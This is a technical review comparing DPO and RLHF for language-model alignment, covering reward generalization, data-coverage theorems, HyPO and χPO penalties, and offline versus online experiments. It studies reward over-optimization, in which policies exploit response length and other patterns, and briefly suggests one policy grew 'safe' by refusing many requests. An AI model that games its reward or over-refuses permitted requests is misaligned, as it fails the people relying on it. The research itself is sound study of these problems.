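A reward model's gradients with respect to its two scores are equal and opposite, and so are DPO's gradients with respect to its two implicit rewards. Yan and colleagues argue that this property of reward models lets RLHF avoid these problems, but they compare the reward model's gradients with respect to scores to DPO's gradients with respect to probabilities.

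A reward model can make the same mistake as the policy in the example. Suppose it scores a response by multiplying its position on the scale from "Never" to "Yes" by a weight that starts at zero. Training on "No" over "Never" makes the weight positive, which gives "Yes" the highest score. Reinforcement learning then shifts probability to "Yes", as far as the KL penalty allows. RLHF has an advantage only if reward models generalize better than policies.

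*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin and others, 2025) gives evidence that explicit and implicit reward models differ. Both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the language model's hidden representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model adds up how much training has changed the log-probability of each token, given the text before it.

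This makes the implicit reward depend more on exact wording. Two paraphrases may have similar hidden representations and therefore similar explicit rewards. But because their tokens differ, training that raised the probability of one paraphrase's tokens may have done little for the other's. The paper finds, in theory and in experiments, that implicit rewards rely more than explicit ones on superficial token-level cues. They often generalize worse, both when the wording shifts and on data like the training data. Fisch and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who also found that explicit reward models generalize better than DPO's implicit rewards.

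The 2023 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover what networks learn from limited comparisons. But better scores don't guarantee a better policy, because reinforcement learning still has to find responses whose scores are correct.

### When the preferred response should lose probability

Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the probability of preferred responses can be what a developer wants. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a good policy should make all of them less likely and better responses more likely.

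In the earlier example with three responses, the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, and with β = 1 the RLHF optimum changes their probabilities from (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) to (0.70, 0.26, 0.05). Suppose the dataset compares only B with C. B is the preferred response, but its probability should still fall from 0.40 to 0.26 because A has a higher reward.

DPO can learn this policy even if A never appears in its training data, provided its implicit reward has to follow the earlier rule based on factual errors. A has no errors, B has one and C has two. Because B is preferred to C 73% of the time, each error lowers the reward by one point, so A's reward is one point higher than B's.

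The extrapolation fails when the pattern in the data no longer matches quality. Suppose A is a confident but fabricated answer with a true reward of −3, and the model has learned to favour confidence because B was more confident than C. Training on B and C produces the same probabilities as before, so the model fits the comparisons equally well, but the expected reward falls from −1.4 to about −2.1.

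Song and colleagues state the condition in terms of function approximation, where shared parameters let a model learn about one response from others. Their favourable result assumes that the data cover the relevant directions in the model class, even if the best responses are missing. They warn that without function approximation, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses.

Preferring "No" to "Never" has the same geometry as preferring B to C. In both cases, the model continues along the line from the rejected response through the preferred one to a new response. Whether that response is better or harmful depends on what changes along that line. Developers can't tell which it is from the fall in the preferred response's log-probability, so they have to sample from the trained policy and judge its responses.

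### What each remedy holds in place

Reward distillation, the method of Fisch and colleagues described earlier, stops the gap between two responses from growing past a finite target. With a single pair, though, it doesn't determine how high or low the two probabilities end up. In the "good film" example with a target difference of 1, training stops at τ = 5 when β = 0.1, by which point the probability of the preferred response has fallen to 0.7%. When β = 1, training stops at τ = 0.5, with that probability at 16%, above where it started.

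On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the distilled policy beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.6% of a judge model's comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. When compared directly, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. A version of distillation that used five reward models did slightly better, beating DPO 49.7% to 46.9%. On the Reddit summaries, this version did particularly well when the training labels favoured short summaries, probably because some of its reward models were trained on data with the opposite bias.

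Other remedies directly penalize drops in probability. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues tested a broader penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the policy assigns less probability to responses that the reference policy tends to produce. In their summarization experiments, DPO with this penalty did not outperform the distillation methods.

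Preventing the preferred response's probability from falling also lowers the RLHF objective when the fall is useful. In the example with A, B and C, keeping B at 0.40 while preserving its correct ratio to C limits A to 0.53, so the objective reaches 0.38 instead of 0.45.

Adding a weighted supervised term, −log π(y_w|x), to the loss goes further. This rewards the policy for reproducing the whole preferred response, including words it shares with the rejected one, such as "film". On its own, the term is lowest when an unrestricted policy puts all its probability on the recorded preferred responses, so it works best when those responses are worth imitating.

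In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the data worked better. DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term did on the full data. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. The remaining pairs tend to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, which is the comparison needed to train refusal.

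## Mid-2024: coverage theorems and stronger penalties

DPO and RLHF can both move probability onto responses that nobody has compared, and whether this helps depends on how the networks generalize. In mid-2024, two theory papers addressed how well the data must cover the possible responses to guarantee a good policy. In June, Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF, provided that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, first released in July 2024, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argued that the KL penalty is too weak to protect either method and proposed a stronger one.

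### Global and local coverage

Both papers assume that the compared responses come from π_ref, so the ratio that measures coverage becomes π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Global coverage means that a single number, C_glo, limits this ratio for every possible policy:

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every π, x and y.

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the response π_ref is least likely to give, so C_glo is at least 1 divided by that response's probability under π_ref. If π_ref gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, then C_glo is 5. If C's probability were 0.1%, C_glo would be 1,000, and if it were zero, C_glo would be infinite.

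Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of π_ref. If C has a reference probability of 0.1% and the KL limit is 0.2, such a policy can produce C at most about 6.3% of the time, so the local constant is 63 instead of 1,000.

Song and colleagues note that the local constant is always finite, because a policy with a finite KL divergence from π_ref never produces a response that π_ref can't. But the constant can still be enormous. If π_ref produces C once in a trillion samples, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.2 can produce it 0.9% of the time, nine billion times as often. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the constant is reasonably small.

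### A small average error can hide a large divergence

The counterexample of Xu and colleagues used a unanimous label and let DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. Song and colleagues wanted a counterexample without either feature. They limit the size of the true reward r*, so that under Bradley-Terry some people always prefer the other response. They also assume that the learned reward r̂ is accurate on average:

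E over y ~ π_ref of [(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²] ≤ ε.

For RLHF, r̂ is the reward model's score. For DPO, it is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. The assumption is strong, since comparisons can't determine that constant, but it is weaker than what is usually required for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent, which is that r̂ be right for every response. Song and colleagues call that requirement unrealistic because supervised learning controls only the average error on data like the training data.

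Their construction has three responses, and π_ref never produces the third. For example, suppose π_ref gives A and B probability 0.5 each and C zero, the rewards are 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and β = 0.1. About 52.5% of people then prefer A to B, and the RLHF optimum is (0.73, 0.27, 0).

If the learned rewards of A and B both fall by 0.1, the mean squared error is only 0.01, and the difference between the rewards is still exactly right, so the policy predicts every preference as well as the optimum does. But lowering a reward by 0.1 at β = 0.1 multiplies the response's probability by e^−1, or 0.37. A and B then have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.63 goes to C. Since π_ref never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty is minus infinity.

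Song and colleagues prove that whenever global coverage fails, some policy satisfies the error condition but has an objective value of minus infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO, even when it reaches the exact minimum of its population loss.

A second construction needs no zero probabilities. Suppose one response has probability 1 in 10,000 under π_ref, and the implicit reward is 10 too high for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error is again 0.01. With β = 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of that response by e^100, so the policy produces almost nothing else. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is then at least 90, and larger errors on rarer responses can make it arbitrarily large. But RLHF would reach the same policy if its reward model had the same error.

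Global coverage rules out such cases. If it holds, the DPO policy's objective value falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C_glo√ε. The proof uses the fact that a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so its shortfall under the true reward can come only from reward errors on the responses that it or the best policy produces. The assumption limits these errors under π_ref, and any other policy gives a response at most C_glo times its probability under π_ref.

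### What a limit on the reward does for RLHF

Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail in the three-response construction if the reward model gave C an infinite score. They rule this out by assuming that all the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The assumption is realistic because developers often clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues see no equally natural way to limit DPO's implicit rewards, which depend on the ratio of two probabilities.

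A limit on the scores also limits the KL divergence. The RLHF optimum must do at least as well on its own objective as π_ref, which pays no penalty:

E over y ~ π of [r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E over y ~ π_ref of [r̂(x, y)].

The two expected rewards can differ by at most 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. For example, if scores lie between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100. RLHF therefore needs coverage only for policies within this KL limit. Its shortfall is at most a constant times C_local√ε, where C_local is the local constant for a KL limit of 2R′/β. This bound is never larger than the corresponding bound for DPO and can be much smaller.

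RLHF's advantage comes from the limit on KL divergence, and DPO can be given the same limit. Song and colleagues describe an ideal version of DPO that first discards every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β. This version has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF, without a separate reward model. Nobody can search through all of a language model's possible policies this way, so Song and colleagues turned the limit into a penalty.

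### HyPO

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds a KL term to the DPO loss:

L_HyPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored comparisons. It then samples new responses from the current policy, uses their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence, and updates the policy using both terms. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

In the earlier example where people compared only A and B, adding a very small KL penalty selects the policy closest to π_ref among those that fit the comparison. That policy gives C a probability of 0.22. The penalty rules out the worst policies, but C is the worst response, and the RLHF optimum for the true rewards gives it only 0.05. A KL penalty can't supply the missing information about C.

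Song and colleagues first tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using three random seeds for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

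With the smaller model, the standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was about 2.5 points for both methods, which makes that gain less certain. HyPO also kept the larger model closer to π_ref when training ran for five passes over the data instead of one.

The penalty achieved this with a very small weight, λ = 0.0001. At that weight, a KL divergence of 50 adds 0.005 to the loss, while the DPO loss on a pair starts at 0.69. A small weight may be enough because the DPO loss hardly changes when probability moves among unseen responses, so it barely counteracts the penalty.

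For chat, the team trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. However, HyPO's online penalty in this experiment also increased with response length, and the paper lists no length penalty for DPO, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers.

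HyPO also takes longer to train than DPO, because generating text is slow. One pass over the chat data took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO, and the summarization runs took 4 to 5 hours, compared with 1 to 2. HyPO needs less memory than PPO because it doesn't use a reward model or a value network.

HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's had in earlier work with a similar setup. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not fully explain why online RLHF works, and suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalize better. The later evidence that explicit reward models depend less on exact wording fits this suggestion.

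### How a KL penalty lets a rare error through

Song and colleagues suspected that RLHF with a KL penalty could fail even when the data cover the best policy well. Huang and colleagues found an example of this failure with four responses and n comparisons. The table gives the probabilities for n = 100, and the last two rows show the optimal policies for the learned reward with β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | D |
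|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimum with KL penalty | 0.40 | <0.001 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| Optimum with chi-squared and KL penalties | 0.93 | <0.001 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

B is the best response, but it is too rare for 100 comparisons to show this reliably. There is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. In that case, the true reward and an incorrect one fit the data equally well, and Huang and colleagues assume that training produces the incorrect one.

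A sensible method would still choose A, which appears in most of the comparisons and beats D. The policy with the KL penalty instead chooses C 60% of the time. Its true expected reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. Both DPO and RLHF produce this policy if DPO's policy class matches the reward class, so the failure doesn't distinguish them.

DPO has also lowered the probability of both responses in its data, A and D, because the learned reward extrapolates wrongly to C.

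A larger β would help here. With β = 0.22, the KL-penalized policy chooses A 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues rule out this fix by adding a second prompt, where A is slightly better than the other responses. A β large enough to prevent the error on the first prompt makes the policy respond too weakly to the small difference on the second. They prove that, with probability at least 6%, the dataset is one where the policy does worse than always answering A by at least a constant divided by log n, whatever β is.

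Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss doesn't help in this example either. Swapping the rewards of B and C leaves the average log-probability under π_ref unchanged, so the supervised term has the same value for the right policy and the wrong one. Earlier guarantees for this remedy required a convex class of rewards, one that contains the average of any two of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form such a class.

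### Deriving a stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E over y ~ π_ref of [(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²].

To get a DPO-like loss from it, consider any penalty that averages f(π/π_ref) over π_ref, where f is a convex function. Slightly raising the probability of y changes expected reward minus β times the penalty at the rate

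r(x, y) − β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

At the optimum, this rate is the same for every response with positive probability. Otherwise, moving some probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the policy. The reward therefore equals β f′(π/π_ref) plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

For the KL penalty, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO's implicit reward. For the chi-squared penalty, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. But the chi-squared optimum can give some responses zero probability, and the formula doesn't hold for them. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and the derivative of the sum is

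φ(z) = z + log z.

Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO:

L_χPO(π) = −E[log σ(βφ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − βφ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The method differs from DPO only in adding the ratio π/π_ref and clipping extreme differences. The next table shows how much more reward, in units of β, a response needs than one whose probability stays at its reference value.

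| Change in probability | KL penalty (DPO) | Chi-squared and KL penalties (χPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a hundredth | −4.6 | −5.6 |
| Doubles | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Rises tenfold | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Rises a hundredfold | 4.6 | 103.6 |
| Rises ten-thousandfold | 9.2 | 10,008 |

With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.46 is enough to raise a response's probability a hundredfold under the KL penalty, while χPO requires an advantage of 10.4. The two methods treat decreases in probability similarly.

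In the earlier example, π_ref produces a response once in a billion samples and the reward model overrates it by 3 points. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum produces almost nothing but this response. The optimum with both penalties produces it only once in 36 million samples, which is 28 times as often as π_ref does.

### A guarantee from covering one good policy

The chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it tracks how far a reward model's errors can grow. Define the coverage coefficient of a policy as the average ratio over its own responses:

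C(π) = E over y ~ π of [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + 2D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

If the root-mean-square reward error under π_ref is e, the average size of the error under π is at most about e√C(π). The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to C(π), which is faster than this bound, so the reward errors can exceed the penalty by at most an amount of order e + e²/β, however far the policy moves. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a limit. In the earlier example, where a policy produces a one-in-a-trillion response 0.9% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.2, but C(π) is about 80 million.

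For χPO, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected reward of the trained policy falls short of that of any comparison policy π̃ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π̃) log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the range of the true reward, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound depends on how well the data cover π̃, but not on how well they cover other policies. In the four-response example, the policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 2, so χPO can get close to it even though the data contain no information about B and C. The usual guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy in the class.

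The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum for the mixed penalty. The bound also requires β to be tuned to C(π̃), which developers don't know. If they choose β from n alone, the bound grows with C(π̃) rather than with its square root.

RLHF can use the same penalty. Developers would train an ordinary reward model and replace the KL term in PPO with a smoothed version of the chi-squared term. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this method. This guarantee doesn't depend on V, because it is easy to limit the range of an explicit reward model.

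### Testing χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries with those in the fine-tuning data. The table shows average win rates over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
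| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO did about equally well at their best settings. χPO was far less sensitive to long training and a small β, which is useful to a developer who can't tune these carefully. It also stayed much closer to π_ref at the same β, so part of its robustness comes from a stronger penalty. The experiment included no DPO runs with β above 0.05, so we can't tell how much of that robustness DPO would have gained from a larger β.

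The experiment also modified the loss in the theorem. The ratio π/π_ref can be large enough to destabilize training, so the team raised it to a power α and tried α = ¼ and α = 1. They also tried two weights for the log term. DPO had neither setting. The paper lists final values of 1.25 and 2, which appear to be 1 + α. If so, five of the six χPO results used the fourth root of the ratio.

In most of those runs the log term had a weight of 0.1, so the penalty for a hundredfold rise in probability was 2.6β, less than DPO's 4.6β. The modified penalty exceeds DPO's only when the probability ratio is above about 6,000. Whole summaries easily reach such ratios, and at a log-ratio of 20 the modified penalty is 149β, compared with 20β for DPO. The results therefore support a penalty that grows faster than the logarithm, but they mostly don't test the chi-squared penalty itself.

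### From infinite constants to very large ones

A language model gives every finite text a nonzero probability, so global coverage always holds if responses have a maximum length. But the constant, C_glo, is too large to be useful in practice. In the 24-token task of Ziegler and colleagues, there were about 10^113 possible continuations, so at least one had a reference probability of 10^−113 or less. C_glo is therefore at least 10^113, and Song and colleagues' bound falls below 1 only if the mean squared error is below about 10^−226.

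The KL divergence in their three-response construction also becomes finite. If C has a reference probability of 10^−113 instead of zero, the policy that produces it 63% of the time has a KL divergence of about 164. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 16, still far more than any reward in the example.

With realistic settings, the local constant is hardly better than the global one. Scores between −5 and 5 with β = 0.1 allow a KL divergence of up to 100. Within that distance, a policy could produce the continuation with reference probability 10^−113 39% of the time, so the local constant is about 4 × 10^112. The theorem shows that RLHF needs a weaker condition, but with these numbers both bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about the policy's quality.

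Limiting the scores protects RLHF more directly. In the construction, the RLHF optimum would produce C 63% of the time only if the reward model scored C about 26 points above A, which is impossible with scores between −5 and 5. But the optimal policy can still raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^100, or about 10^43. That is too little to make a response with probability 10^−113 under π_ref common, but enough for one with probability 10^−40.

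Huang and colleagues' guarantee has a similar problem with long responses. For any policy, C(π) is at least e raised to its KL divergence, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The HyPO policy with a KL divergence of 27 therefore has a coefficient of at least 5 × 10^11. The bound can be small only if n is much larger than C(π̃), so with 100,000 comparisons it covers only policies with a KL divergence below log n, about 11.5. Aouad and colleagues later found the same limit, log M for M comparisons, with a different argument. The required number of comparisons also grows with the square of the factor e^(2R), which is about 400 when rewards range over 3 points.

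Learning a good policy requires broader data coverage when no reward function can explain the preferences. Huang and colleagues study the case where Bradley-Terry fails and the goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from data that cover only one such policy well. The data must also cover the opponent's responses to show how a policy does against its strongest opponent. They propose an iterative version of χPO for this setting, whose guarantee requires this broader coverage.

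Even where the constants are moderate, the negative theorems describe the worst policy the assumptions allow. Song and colleagues prove that a bad policy satisfies the error condition, but not that gradient descent would find it. In the earlier calculation with one parameter per response, training on A and B lowered the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.18. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, DPO's KL divergence was 1.4 to 1.7 times that of HyPO.

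## 2024 to 2026: experiments comparing offline and online training

The coverage theorems describe the worst policies that training could produce. Starting in April 2024, several teams measured how well language models perform when trained on stored responses (offline) and on their own responses (online). Online training usually produced better models, often by a wide margin. The reason is harder to establish, because a comparison of PPO with DPO can change the loss, the responses, the labeller and the amount of tuning at once.

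### Safety, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues followed their counterexample with tests on real preference data. They used the SafeRLHF dataset, which has about 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both answers were safe, they counted the more helpful one as preferred. Otherwise, they counted the safer one. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored the results with published evaluation models not used in training.

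| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh samples, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Xu and colleagues suspected that DPO did badly because the answers in SafeRLHF differed from those the Alpaca model writes. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 percentage points. Filtering the preference pairs raised it further, much as it did in the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues. But removing pairs of two safe answers made the policy less helpful, probably because helpfulness decided which answer was preferred only in those pairs.

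The last row is iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, a learned reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs with the latest policy as the reference. The safety rate reached 99.7% after two rounds, but helpfulness stayed far below PPO's. The policy may have become this safe by refusing many requests.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons of assistant dialogue, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under an independent reward model. Training on fresh samples, as iterative DPO does, thus closed more than half the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's 42% to 30% and iterative DPO's 36% to 28%; the rest were ties.

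PPO had its largest advantage on programming problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%. Iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs lowered it to zero, with many meaningless snippets in the output. But PPO's reward was nearly perfect because it came from running each program on test cases, so these results don't show how well online training works with a reward model learned from limited comparisons.

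Tuning PPO also made a large difference. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% when allowed five attempts. Training it with PPO at a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then normalized the advantages (rescaling how much better or worse each response did than expected), enlarged the batch, and slowly updated the reference policy toward the trained one. With these changes, PPO reached 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, between the two PPO results. On dialogue, even the untuned PPO scored higher than iterative DPO, at 0.706.

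The paper's claim that PPO surpasses other methods in all cases is slightly too strong. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of the introductory problems after PPO and 30.0% after plain fine-tuning. When training started from the first Llama model, iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO (100.0% against 98.6%) but less helpful.

### The same loss with stored and fresh responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, which removes the differences between PPO and DPO. They used four public datasets, which contained the Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and conversations from a site where users compare chatbots. They relabelled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a substitute for human judgement,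 then trained the offline policies directly on these labels. Online training needs labels for new responses, so they trained a second preference model on the same relabelled pairs. This model and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

This setup favours offline training in two ways. The offline labels come directly from the 11-billion-parameter model that later judges the policies, while online training uses an imperfect approximation of that model. The researchers also tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policies but only one setting for the online ones, although that setting came from earlier tuning on summaries. Online policies still generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and the best online policies did better than the best offline ones on all four datasets. The gap was largest on summaries and helpful dialogue.

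Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations, beginning with coverage, the idea that online training does better because it produces many responses that the stored data lack. They saved every labeled pair from an online run. Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. Shuffling the pairs left coverage unchanged, but the policy did hardly better than with the original offline data, except on the chatbot conversations, where results were close to online training. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

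The coverage theorems don't predict this, because they concern how accurate a reward is over a distribution of responses, and shuffling leaves that distribution unchanged. The order matters because the policy changes over a few thousand training steps, and it may learn more from a pair when the responses resemble what it is writing at that point.

**Data quality** didn't explain the gap either. The researchers had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the 11-billion-parameter model label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, although the policy that wrote the data was far better. One likely reason is that the labels only compared good responses with each other, not with the ordinary ones the offline policy was still writing. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. Making the two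 responses differ more in quality didn't help by itself.

Offline policies were worse at judging responses than the smaller preference models, but this did not seem to explain why they wrote worse responses. Used as classifiers, they agreed with the 11-billion-parameter model on about 70% of pairs at best, while the preference models, which had the advantage of reading both responses together, reached 70% to 90% on their training data. Among offline policies, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate. Online policies wrote better responses even though they classified the stored pairs slightly worse than chance.

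To test the effect of the loss, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training, except on the chatbot conversations. With this loss, however, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Imitating a good response may help regardless of what the policy currently writes, whereas a loss based on the difference between two responses seems to depend more on how close they are to the policy's own responses.

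The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. It narrowed faster on two of the three tasks when offline training used shuffled data from the online run.

These experiments are good evidence that training on the policy's own responses matters, even when the labeller learned from the same comparisons. They are weaker evidence of how large the gap would be in other settings, because they used older T5 models and a simulated judge, and most of the conclusions come from comparing curves.

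### Too much optimization without a reward model

The online policies also got worse when they moved too far from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. The 2023 DPO paper left open whether DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

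"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" (2024) reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and a third offline loss called SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest model hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO, which supports the argument for bounded targets.

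The researchers fitted the results with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF,

d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a/b were 3, for example, the best policy would have a KL divergence of about 55. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shape doesn't show that the two methods fail for the same reason. The study contained no RLHF runs of its own.

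Over-optimization is harder to detect in DPO than this curve suggests. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among models of the same size. A developer therefore has to judge generated text to know when to stop training.

Length was part of the problem. The 1-billion-parameter model's implicit rewards followed response length much more closely than those of the larger models. But penalizing length didn't prevent the decline, so the policies must have exploited other patterns too. The win rate also improved at first even as the preferred responses became less probable, and fell only later.

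### A theorem that makes the gap puzzling

None of this explains why fresh responses should help when nobody has judged them. In RLHF, all the human judgements are in the original comparisons. Fitting a reward model to them can't add information and may lose some, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned this into a theorem. It uses the same idea as the earlier argument that the solution sets coincide, but covers restricted model classes. If the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards, and every stage of training reaches its optimum, then offline and online training have the same solutions, however few comparisons there are and whatever responses they cover. With a reference policy, as in DPO, the theorem also requires the best unrestricted policy to be in the policy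 class.

The proof treats both methods as finding the nearest member of a model class, with distance measured by KL divergence. Offline training finds the policy nearest to the data. RLHF first finds the reward model nearest to the data, then finds the policy the network can represent that is nearest to the optimal policy for that reward. If the network can represent that optimal policy exactly, the second step adds no error and both methods produce the same policy.

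This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' coverage theorem. RLHF has an advantage in their theorem because they limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so the two methods have different reward classes.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions with Pythia models on the Reddit summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same comparisons, and the reward model had only one extra layer. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The loss and all the settings were the same as in offline DPO.

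With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO. Its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers varied the number of comparisons. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, more than a second pass over the stored data did. To check that the judge wasn't responsible for these results, the researchers measured the theorem's objective, which combines the likelihood of the preference data with the KL penalty, and found that online training improved it too. If both methods had reached the theorem's optimum, they would have scored the same on this objective, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed.

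### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations from earlier work for the gap between offline and online training. A better KL penalty couldn't explain it, since both versions used the same one. In earlier studies, adding an online penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, had also not fully matched online training. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning data nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making optimization easier, and against extra prompts as the cause of the original gap.

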